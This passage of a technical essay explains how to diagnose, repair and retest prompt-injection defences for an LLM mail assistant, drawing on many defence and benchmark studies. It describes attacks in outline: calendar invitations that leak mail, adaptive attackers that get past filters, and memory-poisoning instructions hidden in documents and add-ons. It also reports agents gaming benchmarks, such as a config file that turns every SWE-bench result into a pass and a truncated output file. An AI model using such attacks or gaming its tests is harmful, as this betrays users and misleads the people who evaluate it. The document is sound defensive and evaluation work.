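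repair effect = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action.

On 62 failures that agents made repeatedly, the best of 13 recent models achieved an effect of 51.3 percentage points, and all 13 failed on the same five. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. The 51.3-point effect isn't comparable with the 14.2% and 30.3% above, because a model gets credit for any action that rescues the run, even if that action isn't at the original mistake. A model that is good at diagnosing failures also may not be good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing failed runs afterwards but the weakest of five at intervening while runs were still in progress.

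Canale and Soulis also cite Naagarajan and Streif, who found that always naming the last step was correct 67–96% of the time on existing benchmarks that use labels, but close to chance on failures that a replay could confirm. A security team that always blames the last layer before the harm could look accurate in the same misleading way.

### Masking, and replay with layers switched off

In a security test, a layer that stops an attack can hide faults in the layers behind it, because they never run on that attack. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor that passes each tool call through four policy layers in order and stops at the first refusal. This is sensible in daily use, but it leaves the later layers untested against attacks that the earlier ones catch.

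Suppose the mail assistant's input filter removes the injected instruction in 150 of the 200 cases, and the model ignores it in another 38. Only 12 cases then reach the later layers, and the test fails in six of them. The overall failure rate is 3%, but the rate among attacks that got past both the filter and the model is 50%. The 50% rate is the one that applies to an attacker who finds wording that both miss.

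To uncover masked faults, testers can replay the recorded runs with one layer switched off at a time. They need an isolated environment, with a fake mail server, invented data and no outside connection, because an attack may well succeed once the layer that usually blocks it is off. Khan found that in one framework design, a resumed run repeats actions it completed before the pause, so a replay connected to a real mailbox could also send the same message twice.

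The replay method depends on the layer. For a layer that acts after the model, such as the recipient check, testers can feed in the recorded tool calls without running the model. But if they switch off the input filter, the model receives different text and its recorded calls no longer apply. Testers then have to rerun the model several times and compare the results with an equal number of fresh runs with every layer on. This comparison serves the same purpose as Canale and Soulis's placebo.

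Testers can replace the model with a short script that issues the tool call the attacker wants. This shows whether the remaining layers would stop the attack if the model were completely fooled.

Switching off one layer at a time can make useful layers look useless. If two layers would each have stopped an attack, removing either one changes nothing. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values to account for interactions between an agent's steps. These values average the effect of adding one element over every order in which the elements could be added. Applied to the two layers, the method gives each half the credit. Five layers have 32 on-off combinations, so testing six cases ten times under each combination would take 1,920 runs. That is manageable for a handful of failures, but the full set of 200 cases would need 64,000 runs.

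A replay must also match the original run closely enough to be informative. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines how randomness, hidden state and the test's own success checks interfere with this, and does not treat matching observations as evidence that a repair would work. The mail assistant's hidden state might include a contact list that has changed since the test, which could alter the recipient check's decision.

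### Diagnosis of the six failures

The mail assistant's testers first compare the mail server's delivery log with the log of the recipient check, which is the sending tool's policy.

In four of the six cases, the server delivered a message for which the recipient check has no entry. In each case, the injected text told the assistant to create a calendar meeting, paste part of an email into the description and invite the attacker. The calendar tool then mailed the invitation itself. The recipient check and the approval prompt cover only the mail tool, so neither ran. The fault is in the check's coverage, so a better rule inside it would not have stopped these messages.

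The fifth message has an entry. The recipient check ran, received the correct address and allowed the message, and the system sent it. The user had authorised one contact at a large public mail provider, but the rule permitted every address at the provider's domain, including the attacker's. When the testers feed the recorded call to a copy of the check with a rule that permits only the contact's address, the check refuses the call, which shows that the code works and the original rule is too broad.

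In the sixth case, the delivery log has no message to the attacker. The injected text told the assistant to save a reply as a draft and then send it. The assistant saved the draft, but the recipient check blocked it from being sent. The success criterion counts only delivered mail, but the program that implements it searches every stored message, sent or not. The assistant met the security requirement, so the test needs correcting.

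| Cases | Did the recipient check run? | Did it receive the action? | Was its decision right? | Did the system carry it out? | Location of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | – | – | – | Calendar tool's separate mail path |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Rule allows a whole domain |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Success check counts a draft as sent |

Success checks can also miss attacks that worked. In *METAPI*, a toolkit that builds injection tests from existing agent benchmarks, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) prefer checks that look for a particular tool call with particular arguments, because these give stable results. But exact matching can miss a leak when the agent has paraphrased the stolen text, so they use a language model as judge for those cases. The mail assistant's requirement concerns only recipients, so its testers can check the delivery log instead of using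 a judge.

Replaying the cases with the recipient check switched off confirms part of the diagnosis. The sixth case now produces a real delivery, which shows that the check had been blocking it. The other five end exactly as before, so replay alone can't show whether the check never ran in those cases or ran and wrongly approved the recipient. The testers need the logs to tell.

The input filter and the model let the injected instruction through in all six cases, and improving them would reduce how many attacks reach the later layers. But meeting the zero-failure requirement depends on the recipient check, which must cover every route for outgoing mail and apply a rule that matches what the user authorised.

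The testers then check whether the filter or the model hid the same faults in other cases. They switch off the input filter, replace the model with a script that issues the attacker's calls, and run all 200 cases again. Suppose 31 cases involve a calendar invitation, and all 31 now end with mail to the attacker. Twenty-seven of them had passed the original test because the filter or the model stopped the attack before it reached the calendar tool.

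## Experiments on repairs: which changes withstand new attacks

The company could try to repair its mail assistant by extending the recipient check to calendar invitations, retraining the model to ignore injected instructions, or putting a stronger filter in front of the model. Any of these might make the failed cases pass, but in experiments, many repairs that stopped nearly every static attack have failed against attackers who adapted to them.

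He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, compared two methods of retraining Qwen3.6-27B: the existing SecOPD and their own, PIPETTE. Static attacks succeeded about 0.5% of the time against either version, so a static test could not have distinguished them. An adaptive search then succeeded against the SecOPD version in 12 of 40 cases and against the PIPETTE version in 2.

### Retraining on successful attacks

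PIPETTE is a form of adversarial training. The developer runs an automated attacker against the model, collects the injections that work, and trains the model on them until it ignores them and continues the user's task.

In an experiment by He and colleagues, training a model on injections from the more successful of two attackers left it more vulnerable to new attacks. The attackers were two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, each a language model that writes injections and learns from a reward for every one that works. On 560 cases from the benchmark *AgentDyn* (2026), PISmith succeeded at least once against the small model Qwen3-4B in 68.75% of cases, and RL-Hammer in 33.39%. He and colleagues trained one copy of the model on each tool's successful injections. They then tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo cases, using one static attack and two adaptive searches that were absent from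 the training, and scored each copy by whichever attack did best. Attacks succeeded in 19 of the 40 cases (47.5%) against the copy trained on PISmith's injections and in 11 (27.5%) against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

They attribute this to the attack tools repeating themselves. Every success earns the same reward, so training pushes a tool to reuse whatever strategy worked first, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these act on wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing letter case or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of rewordings of one strategy may learn to resist only that strategy.

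PIPETTE's own attack tool therefore earns an extra reward for new strategies. One language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, and an algorithm condenses the descriptions into 32 basic strategies. Another model then grades, from 0 to 1, how fully the known strategies explain each new injection. If the attack succeeds, the extra reward is

novelty reward = 1 − explained share,

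and if it fails, the extra reward is zero. The program rebuilds the list every 25 training steps and keeps the old entries, so returning to an earlier strategy earns almost nothing.

He and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second training method, in which the model learns to copy what it did when no attack was present. The table gives the number of cases lost out of 40:

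| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The evidence against PISmith is weak. It produced the weaker defence in three of the four rows, but two of those gaps are only one or two cases. The third gap, of eight cases, could also be luck, since by Fisher's exact test a difference that large between two independent groups of 40 would arise by chance about one time in ten.

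The evidence for rewarding new strategies is better. Training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the strongest defence in every row. On Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE's tool broke 70.54% of the training cases, close to PISmith's rate, and collected a similar number of injections (8,299 against 7,132). Yet the model trained on PIPETTE's injections lost 8 cases, compared with 19 for the model trained on PISmith's. Something other than the success rate must explain the difference. Variety is a plausible explanation, but the tools also differ in how they sample attacks, and He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement.

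*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites another experiment that supports the same conclusion. Adding machine-written attacks clustered on two templates to a training set raised the attack success rate on an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. Retraining can also move a weakness to another channel. The paper describes an Anthropic report that training a model to recognise injections in tool results left early versions more likely to follow instructions in text the user had pasted in.

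Training against attacks can also make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. After copying-based training on PIPETTE's attacks, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in only 2 cases, but its benign utility fell from 40.2% to 29.9%. He and colleagues' full method avoids this loss. It rewards the model for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's, and for checking whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. It also rewards individual tokens that are likelier when the model has been told to ignore the injection than when it has been told to obey it. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B's benign utility was 41.2%, and Qwen3-4B completed 63 of 97 ordinary tasks, up from 60 before training.

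With the full method, adaptive searches succeeded in 0% to 10% of the 40 cases on the three models tested. He and colleagues chose cases in which static attacks had already succeeded against an undefended Qwen3-4B, so these rates aren't estimates for the whole benchmark. The attacker was a small model with about 250 attempts per case. Its prompts contained nothing about PIPETTE, so it could learn about the defence only from the agent's behaviour.

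Attack success rates for Meta-SecAlign, an older retraining method, seem to depend heavily on the attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested it on AgentDojo and used an automated search to raise the attack success rate from a reported 2% to 96%. When He and colleagues used the same kind of search on a Meta-SecAlign version of Llama-3.1-8B, they reached only 12.5%. But their search succeeded only 17.5% of the time against the undefended Llama, so either the attacker was weak or the model was not capable enough to carry out the attacker's tasks. Their result on GPT-OSS-20B is more informative, since the same attacker succeeded in 92.5% of cases before PIPETTE's training and 10% afterwards.

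### Filtering what the agent reads

Bhagwatkar and colleagues proposed the Sanitizer, a filter that uses a language model to rewrite every tool result before the agent reads it, leaving out suspected injections. PromptArmor, an earlier filter, uses a model to identify the injected passage and then deletes the matching text. On AgentDojo's static attacks, with GPT-4o as the agent, the attack success rate was 0% with the Sanitizer, and PromptArmor's published rate is 0.47%.

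The Sanitizer lowered benign utility from 83.0% to 74.1%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that had repeatedly failed and concluded that the Sanitizer had removed necessary content in only two. They attributed the other seven failures to the agent's own mistakes.

They then attacked both filters in three stages on AgentDojo's simulated chat workspace (the Slack suite). Each stage covered only the cases that had survived the one before. They began with an existing AgentDojo attack and went on to seven new templates that present the injected instruction as harmless, trusted-looking metadata. Finally, a language model that knew about the defence revised its attacks over ten rounds. The cumulative attack success rates were:

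| Filter | Existing attack | After new templates | After adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 30.0% |

Most of the drop in PromptArmor's performance came before any attacker adapted. The seven static templates, which were new, beat it in a further 64% of cases. Testing on a held-out set of static attacks could have exposed this weakness with little effort. The adaptive stage mattered more for the Sanitizer, where it succeeded in a fifth of the cases the defense had withstood until then.

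Bhagwatkar and colleagues designed both the Sanitizer and the attacks they used to compare it with a rival. The claim of "perfect security" in their abstract applies to the attacks included in the public benchmarks. Ten is also a small number of revision rounds.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with far more computing power. They studied twelve defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Their automated attacks ran in a loop, generating injections, scoring the results and revising the promising ones. When the target was a filter, the attacker also received the filter's confidence score.

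Adaptive attacks got past three of the four filters (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the injections that got through read like ordinary office procedure, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked legitimate text. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem either. Two defences that only change the prompt, labelling untrusted text and repeating the user's request after it, had kept the success rate of static attacks as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them more than 95% of the time.

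Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which over 500 people together broke every scenario in a subset where the automated search broke 69%.

Few real attackers can read a filter's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues warn that their rates cannot be compared between defences, because they followed each defence's original test. Their results show that a determined attacker can beat these filters, but how often that will happen to a deployed product depends on who attacks it.

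### Deciding on each tool call

Progent, the tool-call policy system mentioned earlier, uses ordinary code to check every tool call the agent proposes against a set of rules. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the call.

A language model may write these rules, which is a weakness. *Progent* (2025) also includes prompts for a model that decides, after a tool result arrives, whether the rules need updating. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that if the result contains an injection, the update could loosen the rules.

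CaMeL, another such system, keeps untrusted text out of the planning. One model writes a short program from the user's request alone, and a second model, which has no tools, extracts data from untrusted content. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its origin and permitted readers. It checks those labels against the policy before each tool call. An attacker's email can't add a step to the plan, though it may still insert a false date.

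A fixed plan makes the agent less flexible. It suits a request such as "send Anna the March report" better than "deal with whatever this email asks for". Narisetty and colleagues cite CaMeL's published results, in which the agent completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The loss is much larger with GPT-4o. Bhagwatkar and colleagues list a benign utility of 53.6% with CaMeL and 83.0% without it, and CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens. CaMeL can ask the user to approve a step that depends on untrusted content, but this has the usual weaknesses of human approval. Its developers also demonstrated two side channels (indirect ways for information to leak), one of which works through errors that the attacker triggers.

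Narisetty and colleagues ran an independent adaptive test of Progent. Their agent used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments. A static attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. They then wrote an attack aimed at the model that updates Progent's rules. It disguised the harmful action as a necessary step that someone had already authorised, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time.

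That result is weak evidence, because an adaptive attack that does worse than the static one was probably a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise also made the injection less forceful to the agent. They tried only one handwritten template and didn't test attacks that use only permitted actions. One of the three environments adds no information, since attacks there failed even without Progent. In the banking environment, the adaptive attack succeeded slightly more often than the static one (3.7% against 1.9%). Narisetty and colleagues describe the increase as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than the standard deviation of either figure (1.3 and 0.7 points).

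The defence also reduced utility under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues state that their results are preliminary and not peer-reviewed. Their employer, LaunchSafe, bases its security product on this kind of defence.

*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports a more informative adaptive test of a related system, CoDA. CoDA enforces a policy while the model generates output, so the model cannot produce a forbidden call. With a policy fixed before the attack, the attack success rate stayed at 0%. When a language model selected the policy, attackers breached around 10% of scenarios in a banking suite and none in three others. This supports the suspicion that the model choosing the rules is easier to attack than the code enforcing them. The 0% result still depends on a sound policy, and an attacker may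 be able to steer the agent among the actions the policy allows.

A check on tool calls can also depend on a model's behaviour instead of a rule. *AttriGuard* (2026) weakens the untrusted text that might be ordering a call, then tests whether the agent would still make the call. Adaptive attacks succeeded 6.56% of the time when the agent used Gemini and 9.84% when it used Llama, while several rival defences did much worse. Attackers could get past the check by making their task look like a helpful step towards the user's goal, because the agent would then take that step without an explicit order.

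*AgentDyn* doesn't fill the gap for Progent and CaMeL, because it mainly examines whether the defences are practical and acknowledges that its attacks are weak against recent models. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it retested both defences on more open-ended tasks and found that suitable policies were hard to assign and that the defences blocked legitimate work.

The table below compares the main repairs. The tests used different models, cases and attackers, so small differences between rows don't show that one repair is better than another.

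| Repair | Layer | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIPETTE | Model | 0.5% | 5.0% | 93.8%, 92.8% |
| SecOPD | Model | 0.5% | 30.0% | 93.8%, 84.5% |
| PromptArmor | Input filter | 0.5% | 75.5% (chat workspace) | No figure |
| Sanitizer | Input filter | 0% | 30.0% (chat workspace) | 83.0%, 74.1% |
| Progent | Tool-call policy | 4.2% | 2.6% (one template) | 45.2%, 27.1% (under attack) |
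| CaMeL | Tool-call policy | 0% | No figure | 83.0%, 53.6% |

The policies look best in the adaptive column partly because they have faced weaker attackers. Narisetty and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested this class of defence against the varied, independent attacks that defeated the filters. A deterministic check should still be harder to defeat than a filter, provided that no model writes its rules and no action can bypass it.

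### Filters and training as partial layers

A developer can fairly reply that a filter that a determined attacker can bypass still stops everyone else. Nasr and colleagues themselves call detectors "useful—but limited", noting that they are easy to deploy and block unsophisticated attacks.

Suppose the mail assistant receives 1,000 injections a month, of which 950 are copies of known attacks and 50 come from people who have studied the product. A filter that stops 99% of the copies and 10% of the rest lets about 55 through. That 95% reduction is well worth having, but 45 of the 55 come from the people who studied the product, who may do the most damage.

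A defence can also lower the attack success rate without reducing the number of kinds of attack that work. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study, ASPIRE, that compared three defences: PIGuard, spotlighting, and MELON, which reruns the agent with a harmless request to see whether it still makes the same tool calls. PIGuard lowered the attack success rate the most but removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, fewer than MELON's 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

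Filters and training are most valuable where no rule on tool calls can help. For example, an injected sentence might make the assistant summarise a contract misleadingly, and the policy can't block this if the assistant makes no forbidden call. Training or filtering might prevent that harm, though imperfectly.

Some developers combine the layers. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran an agent on a real machine with live test accounts for email and chat and a small cryptocurrency wallet. Without an added defence, attack success rates ranged from 10.7% to 29.6% across five models. With GPT-5.3-Codex, an input filter and an authorisation check on tool calls together blocked every harmful action or sent it to a person for review. In a separate set of ordinary tasks, the defence interrupted 1.00% of 899 tool calls. But Zhao and colleagues tailored the defence to their own benchmark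 and caution against treating it as general protection.

The mail assistant's filter and training are likewise worth keeping, but they can't take the place of a repair to the recipient check.

### What a retest needs

Suppose the company extends the recipient check to calendar invitations and changes its rule so that authorising one address no longer authorises the whole domain. The testers have to find out whether these changes worked.

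They should start by rerunning the five genuine failures with at least as many attempts as before. This takes little effort, and if any failure recurs, the repair is inadequate and further tests of it are unnecessary.

Variants of those cases test whether the repair covers the fault or only the example that revealed it. They have to change something the repair depends on, since RL-Hammer's superficial variety suggests that changing a few words isn't enough. Variants for the calendar fault use other tools that can send mail by themselves, perhaps by sharing a document or setting up automatic forwarding. Variants for the rule use other addresses at the same provider, addresses at other providers, and lookalikes of the authorised address.

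The people who made the repair can anticipate many of these variants, so the testers also need held-out attacks. PromptArmor's 64-point drop came from seven templates that differed in kind from the benchmark's usual attack. The testers can record which techniques the held-out set contains and which succeed, to avoid collecting 200 versions of one idea. Damianakis and Psounis do this with a published classification of 34 techniques. On AgentDojo, their attack tool found a working injection against Qwen3.6-35B for over 90% of the techniques, and no rival tool exceeded 65%. A general search can evidently miss a weakness that a narrower one finds. In a test that Damianakis and Psounis cite, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique.

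The adaptive attacker should know how the repair works and have enough attempts to use that knowledge. If a language model writes or updates the policy, the attacker should target that model as well as the agent. The testers should also run the same attacker against the unrepaired assistant. If the attacker fails there too, its failure against the repaired version is no evidence that the repair works, which was the problem with the 0% environment in the Progent test. For the recipient check, the testers can again use a script in place of the model.

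Finally, the retest needs ordinary tasks, including some that involve the behaviour the repair changed. The assistant should still be able to invite an authorised colleague to a meeting, or write to a customer's second address when the user asks. A fault in either might not show up in a general utility score if the task set contains few invitations or new addresses.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) gives an extreme example of what happens without such tasks. In its defence, one language model tracks the user's intent while another approves or rejects each action. Before any special training, the defence's attack success rate was 0% on the original attack, but it rejected nearly every action and its benign utility was also 0%. Adaptive attacks that targeted both models then succeeded 37.5% of the time.

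## Audits of the tests: correcting a faulty test without weakening it

Rerunning a test is useful only if the test measures the security requirement. One of the mail assistant's six failures, the unsent draft, came from an error in the test. Researchers who audited public benchmarks found many similar errors, as well as tests that insecure or unfinished work could pass.

### Two faults in AgentDojo

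Bhagwatkar and colleagues audited AgentDojo while using it to evaluate their own filter. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, but AgentDojo's injection had overwritten the amount and the account number. GPT-4o obeyed the injection by sending the attacker a small payment, then asked the user for the bill's details. AgentDojo recorded the user's task as failed, but no agent could have completed it from that file. When the researchers restored the bill and put the injection below it, GPT-4o paid both the bill and the attacker.

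The other fault was in the checks on user tasks. In one task, the agent must summarise an article and send the summary to Alice. AgentDojo required Alice's inbox to grow by exactly one message, but the injection also told the agent to message Alice. An agent that sent both messages failed the user's task, even though Alice had received the summary. Bhagwatkar and colleagues replaced such counts with checks on content.

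This second correction is open to dispute. AgentDojo's version of utility under attack doesn't allow the attacker's side effects, so the extra message should count against the agent. In the published example, the agent passes the corrected check even though the transcript shows Alice receiving only the attacker's link, not the summary. Either the transcript omits a step or the new check is too lenient.

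With both corrections, utility under attack for undefended GPT-4o rose from 60.87% to 72.19%. (The 50.0% given earlier came from a different attack.) The attack success rate barely changed, from 34.22% to 34.32%, so the corrections didn't make the agent look more secure. They also reduced the lead that the researchers' own filter had over the undefended agent in utility under attack, from 7.1 points to 0.4, which makes it harder to suspect the researchers of choosing the corrections to favor their own work.

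### A correction that looks like weakening

In Agent Security Bench, an agent plans a task in at least two steps and picks tools for each step from a list. The benchmark then adds the attacker's tool to every step, whether or not the agent picked it, and records a successful attack if the agent calls it. In one case, an agent assessing an investment picks a market-data tool and a portfolio tool, and the benchmark adds a tool called LoanFraud to both steps.

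Bhagwatkar and colleagues stopped the benchmark from adding the tool. It stayed on the list, but the agent now had to pick it. They summarise the effect on GPT-4o as a fall in the attack success rate from 73.58% to 9.25%. In their detailed results, however, 73.58% belongs to an agent with a defence that marks off untrusted text, and the undefended agent scored 67.50%. The fall is very large either way. The detailed attack success rates, with and without their filter, the Sanitizer, are:

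| Agent | Original, no defence | Original, with Sanitizer | Revised, no defence | Revised, with Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.50% | 16.33% | 9.25% | 2.58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.58% | 9.42% | 52.92% | 7.25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.92% | 4.83% | 10.75% | 3.00% |

Someone who knew only that the team had edited the test, and that most of GPT-4o's failures had then disappeared, would reasonably suspect weakening.

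The case for the correction is that the original benchmark let the attacker insert a tool into the agent's plan. The threat model excludes this, because the attacker can only plant text. The benchmark could also count an attack as successful when the agent's own plan was safe.

But the original test did measure how an agent responds to an injection when a malicious tool is already available. Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that adding the tool effectively forces the attack to succeed, but their own figures contradict this. GPT-4o did not use the tool in about a third of the original cases, and filtering the injected text reduced the attack success rate to 16.33%, so most of the successes depended on the text.

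*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstrated attack that hid instructions in a legitimate add-on for Claude. The user had installed and trusted the add-on, and invoking it loaded the hidden instructions into the agent's context.

The revised test may also be too lenient. Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe a benchmark in which the agent picks its tools for both steps before it reads any tool result. An injection in a tool result can persuade the agent to call a malicious tool it has already picked, but arrives too late to make it pick one. This would explain why Llama's rate fell so little, since Llama tended to use every tool on the list and so probably had the attacker's tool even when the benchmark didn't supply it. GPT-4o's improvement seems to come mostly from picking fewer tools, so it is poor evidence that the model resists injected text.

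Whether the change is a correction therefore depends on the requirement. If the requirement covers only agents whose installed tools are all trustworthy, the original test was wrong and removing the forced tool is right. If it also covers an agent with a malicious tool installed, the change weakens the test by dropping a real threat. A team that cares about both situations should keep both versions of the test and report their results separately. Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise against using Agent Security Bench for future evaluations, partly because its tools take no arguments and an agent can get full marks for utility by calling all of them.

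### Tests that pass too easily

A test that is too strict usually gets attention because someone wants the failure to go away, but nobody has the same reason to question a pass. The audits of lenient tests described here mostly cover programming and other agent tasks, but prompt-injection tests can have the same faults.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, a coding agent that looks for ways to score highly on a benchmark without doing the tasks. On SWE-bench, a popular collection of real programming problems, an agent can do this by adding a nine-line configuration file that the test program loads automatically and that changes every result to a pass. This works because SWE-bench runs its tests in the container that holds the agent's work. It restores its own test files first but keeps any new files. BenchJack found 219 flaws in all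 and produced a working exploit for each of ten benchmarks, getting near-perfect scores on nine of them.

In many of these flaws, the evaluator relies on something that the tested agent controls. The mail assistant's test would have this problem if its success check used a log that the assistant could edit, because an injection could make the assistant send a message and then delete the log entry.

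The researchers then alternated between running BenchJack and repairing the flaws it found. On four benchmarks, the share of tasks BenchJack could cheat on fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, and on two of them it reached zero within three rounds. The researchers had chosen benchmarks without fatal design flaws, so the repairs may work less well on benchmarks that have them. Because BenchJack both guided the repairs and measured their success, a different auditor might still find flaws in the two benchmarks that reached zero.

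BenchJack shows that cheating is possible, but not how many published results are wrong. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined actual results from five programming benchmarks. In one, the agent had to save a program's state as a compressed file, and the official test checked only that the file was smaller than another. The agent passed by cutting off the end of the file, which left it unreadable.

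In TestJack, a language model splits each task description into requirements and writes new tests for any that a passing solution may violate. A new test counts against the solution only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it and the audited solution fails it. A second model then decides whether the test checks something the task description asks for. Of 4,487 passing solutions, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one such test. Rescoring them reduced the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

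The two safeguards catch different mistakes. A test written only from the task description may check for the wrong answer, and running the reference solution exposes the error. The second model is meant to reject tests that require an incidental choice, such as the wording of an error message, which may happen when a test is written only from the reference solution. When a description is too vague to determine what is correct, Yao and colleagues report a fault in the description instead of failing the solution.

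Both judges are language models, so the 34.4% depends on how well they read the descriptions. Because the audit covers only passing solutions, it can only lower scores. A team that looks for test errors only among its failures has the opposite bias. The mail assistant's testers found the unsent draft by reviewing failures and haven't yet examined any of the 194 passes for errors in the success check.

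### Checking the effect of the attack

Some security tests are lenient because they check for signs of a defence instead of its effect. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured whether coding agents write secure programs. They hoped to reuse security tests from an existing collection of known vulnerabilities, but five security experts judged those tests unfit. Many of the tests inspected the program's source text, so a solution could sometimes pass by including certain comments.

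The experts rewrote the tests to attack the running program and observe what happened. They accepted a rewritten security test only if it failed the vulnerable program and passed the fixed one. As a control, Wu and colleagues then pasted the lines of the fix into the vulnerable program as comments. The program was still vulnerable, so any test that passed it was probably matching text in the source code.

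The equivalent mistake for the mail assistant would be to test whether the recipient check was turned on in its settings. The check was on in all five genuine failures, so the assistant would have passed each time.

A test tied to one fix can also be too strict. The team might repair the calendar fault by stopping the calendar tool from mailing any invitations. No mail would then reach the attacker, but the repaired assistant would fail a test that required a refusal in the recipient check's log.

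Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AuraForge*, measured how common this problem is in tests of program code. Their system writes security tests that check whether the attack had its effect, however the program prevents it. To test protection against unauthorised access, for example, it accepts either a refusal or a redirect to another page. They compared these tests with ones written by the programs' maintainers, using 2,450 solutions that all worked as intended:

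| Tests | Vulnerable solutions rejected | Secure solutions wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Written by maintainers | 98.3% | 16.7% |
| Written by AuraForge | 98.6% | 2.8% |

The maintainers' tests wrongly rejected about 106 secure solutions, 68 of them because the test required a detail of the original fix. Testing the attack's effect doesn't account for the whole difference, because the maintainers' tests that did so still wrongly rejected 12.0% of secure solutions, compared with 20.7% for those that checked the outcome of the fix.

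The researchers assumed that both sets of tests were right whenever they agreed on a solution, which happened 93% of the time, and ran attacks to settle only the other 179 cases. An error shared by both sets would go unnoticed, so the true error rates could be higher. AuraForge's tests also missed 25 vulnerable solutions. In 14 of these, the test never observed the vulnerable behaviour, mostly because it had replaced part of the program with a stand-in. A prompt-injection test that uses a fake mail server could fail in the same way if the fake server ignores calendar invitations.

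### Attacks missing from the test

A test whose checks are all correct can still pass an insecure system if it leaves out the attack that would expose the flaw. Chang and colleagues classify injections by nine properties, each with two possible values. For instance, an injection may be visible or hidden, and it may act at once or wait for a condition. The nine properties form 36 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of values, for a total of 144. Across nine benchmarks, 19 of the 144 combinations (13.2%) never occurred. Of those 19, 15 were among the 36 combinations in which both properties take their rarer value.

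Testing combinations of attack properties matters because real attacks use them. In one attack on Microsoft's M365 Copilot, a document contained instructions for the assistant to write the requested summary and then ask whether it had helped. Any reply from the user caused the assistant to store a malicious instruction in its long-term memory. The attack waits for a condition and changes what the agent remembers, so testing each property separately could miss it.

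Chang and colleagues tried to fill one gap by modifying 40 AgentDojo cases in which no attack had succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna. They had a language model rewrite each case so that the injection depended on a condition, stayed on the user's topic, and changed only the content of an action. Attacks then succeeded in 7 of the 40 cases (17.5%) with no defence, in 3 with PromptArmor, and in 1 with CaMeL. The success rate could not have fallen, because they had picked a model with no failures on the original cases, but seven successes are too many to attribute to chance.

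No team can test all 512 combinations of the nine properties, and some are irrelevant to the requirement being tested. An injection that makes the mail assistant misreport an invoice total is harmful, but it sends nothing to the wrong address. A more relevant missing case would be an injection that adds the attacker's address to the user's contacts, if the recipient check later treats contacts as authorised. Adding this case makes the test stricter, so the testers should also run the revised test on the unrepaired assistant. Otherwise, they can't compare the scores before and after the repair.

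### Conditions for a legitimate correction

These audits suggest five conditions for correcting a test, and the unsent draft is a useful case for trying them out. The proposed correction makes the success check search the mail server's delivery log instead of every stored message.

**The team states how the test's verdict contradicts the written requirement.** The requirement concerns mail that reaches an unauthorised address, and the draft reached nobody, so the program's verdict was wrong. The wording has to date from before the failure, because a team could otherwise rewrite the requirement to get around this condition. A team could also read the requirement too narrowly. If the assistant schedules the message for the next morning, it reaches the attacker after the test has finished, so the testers should wait until all scheduled messages have gone out. They should also consider that the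 user might later send the draft without noticing the address, since the attack would arguably have caused that delivery too.

**Someone other than the person making the repair decides.** The developer of the recipient check probably understands the draft case best and has the most to gain from its removal. They can propose the correction and supply the evidence, but a tester from outside the team should decide whether to accept it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues would not meet this condition by themselves, although they released the revised versions for others to examine. A reviewer who reads only the developer's summary is independent in name only. Access to the raw logs and both versions of the program solves that problem, but such access doesn't help if the reviewer and the developer answer to the same manager, who has promised a release date.

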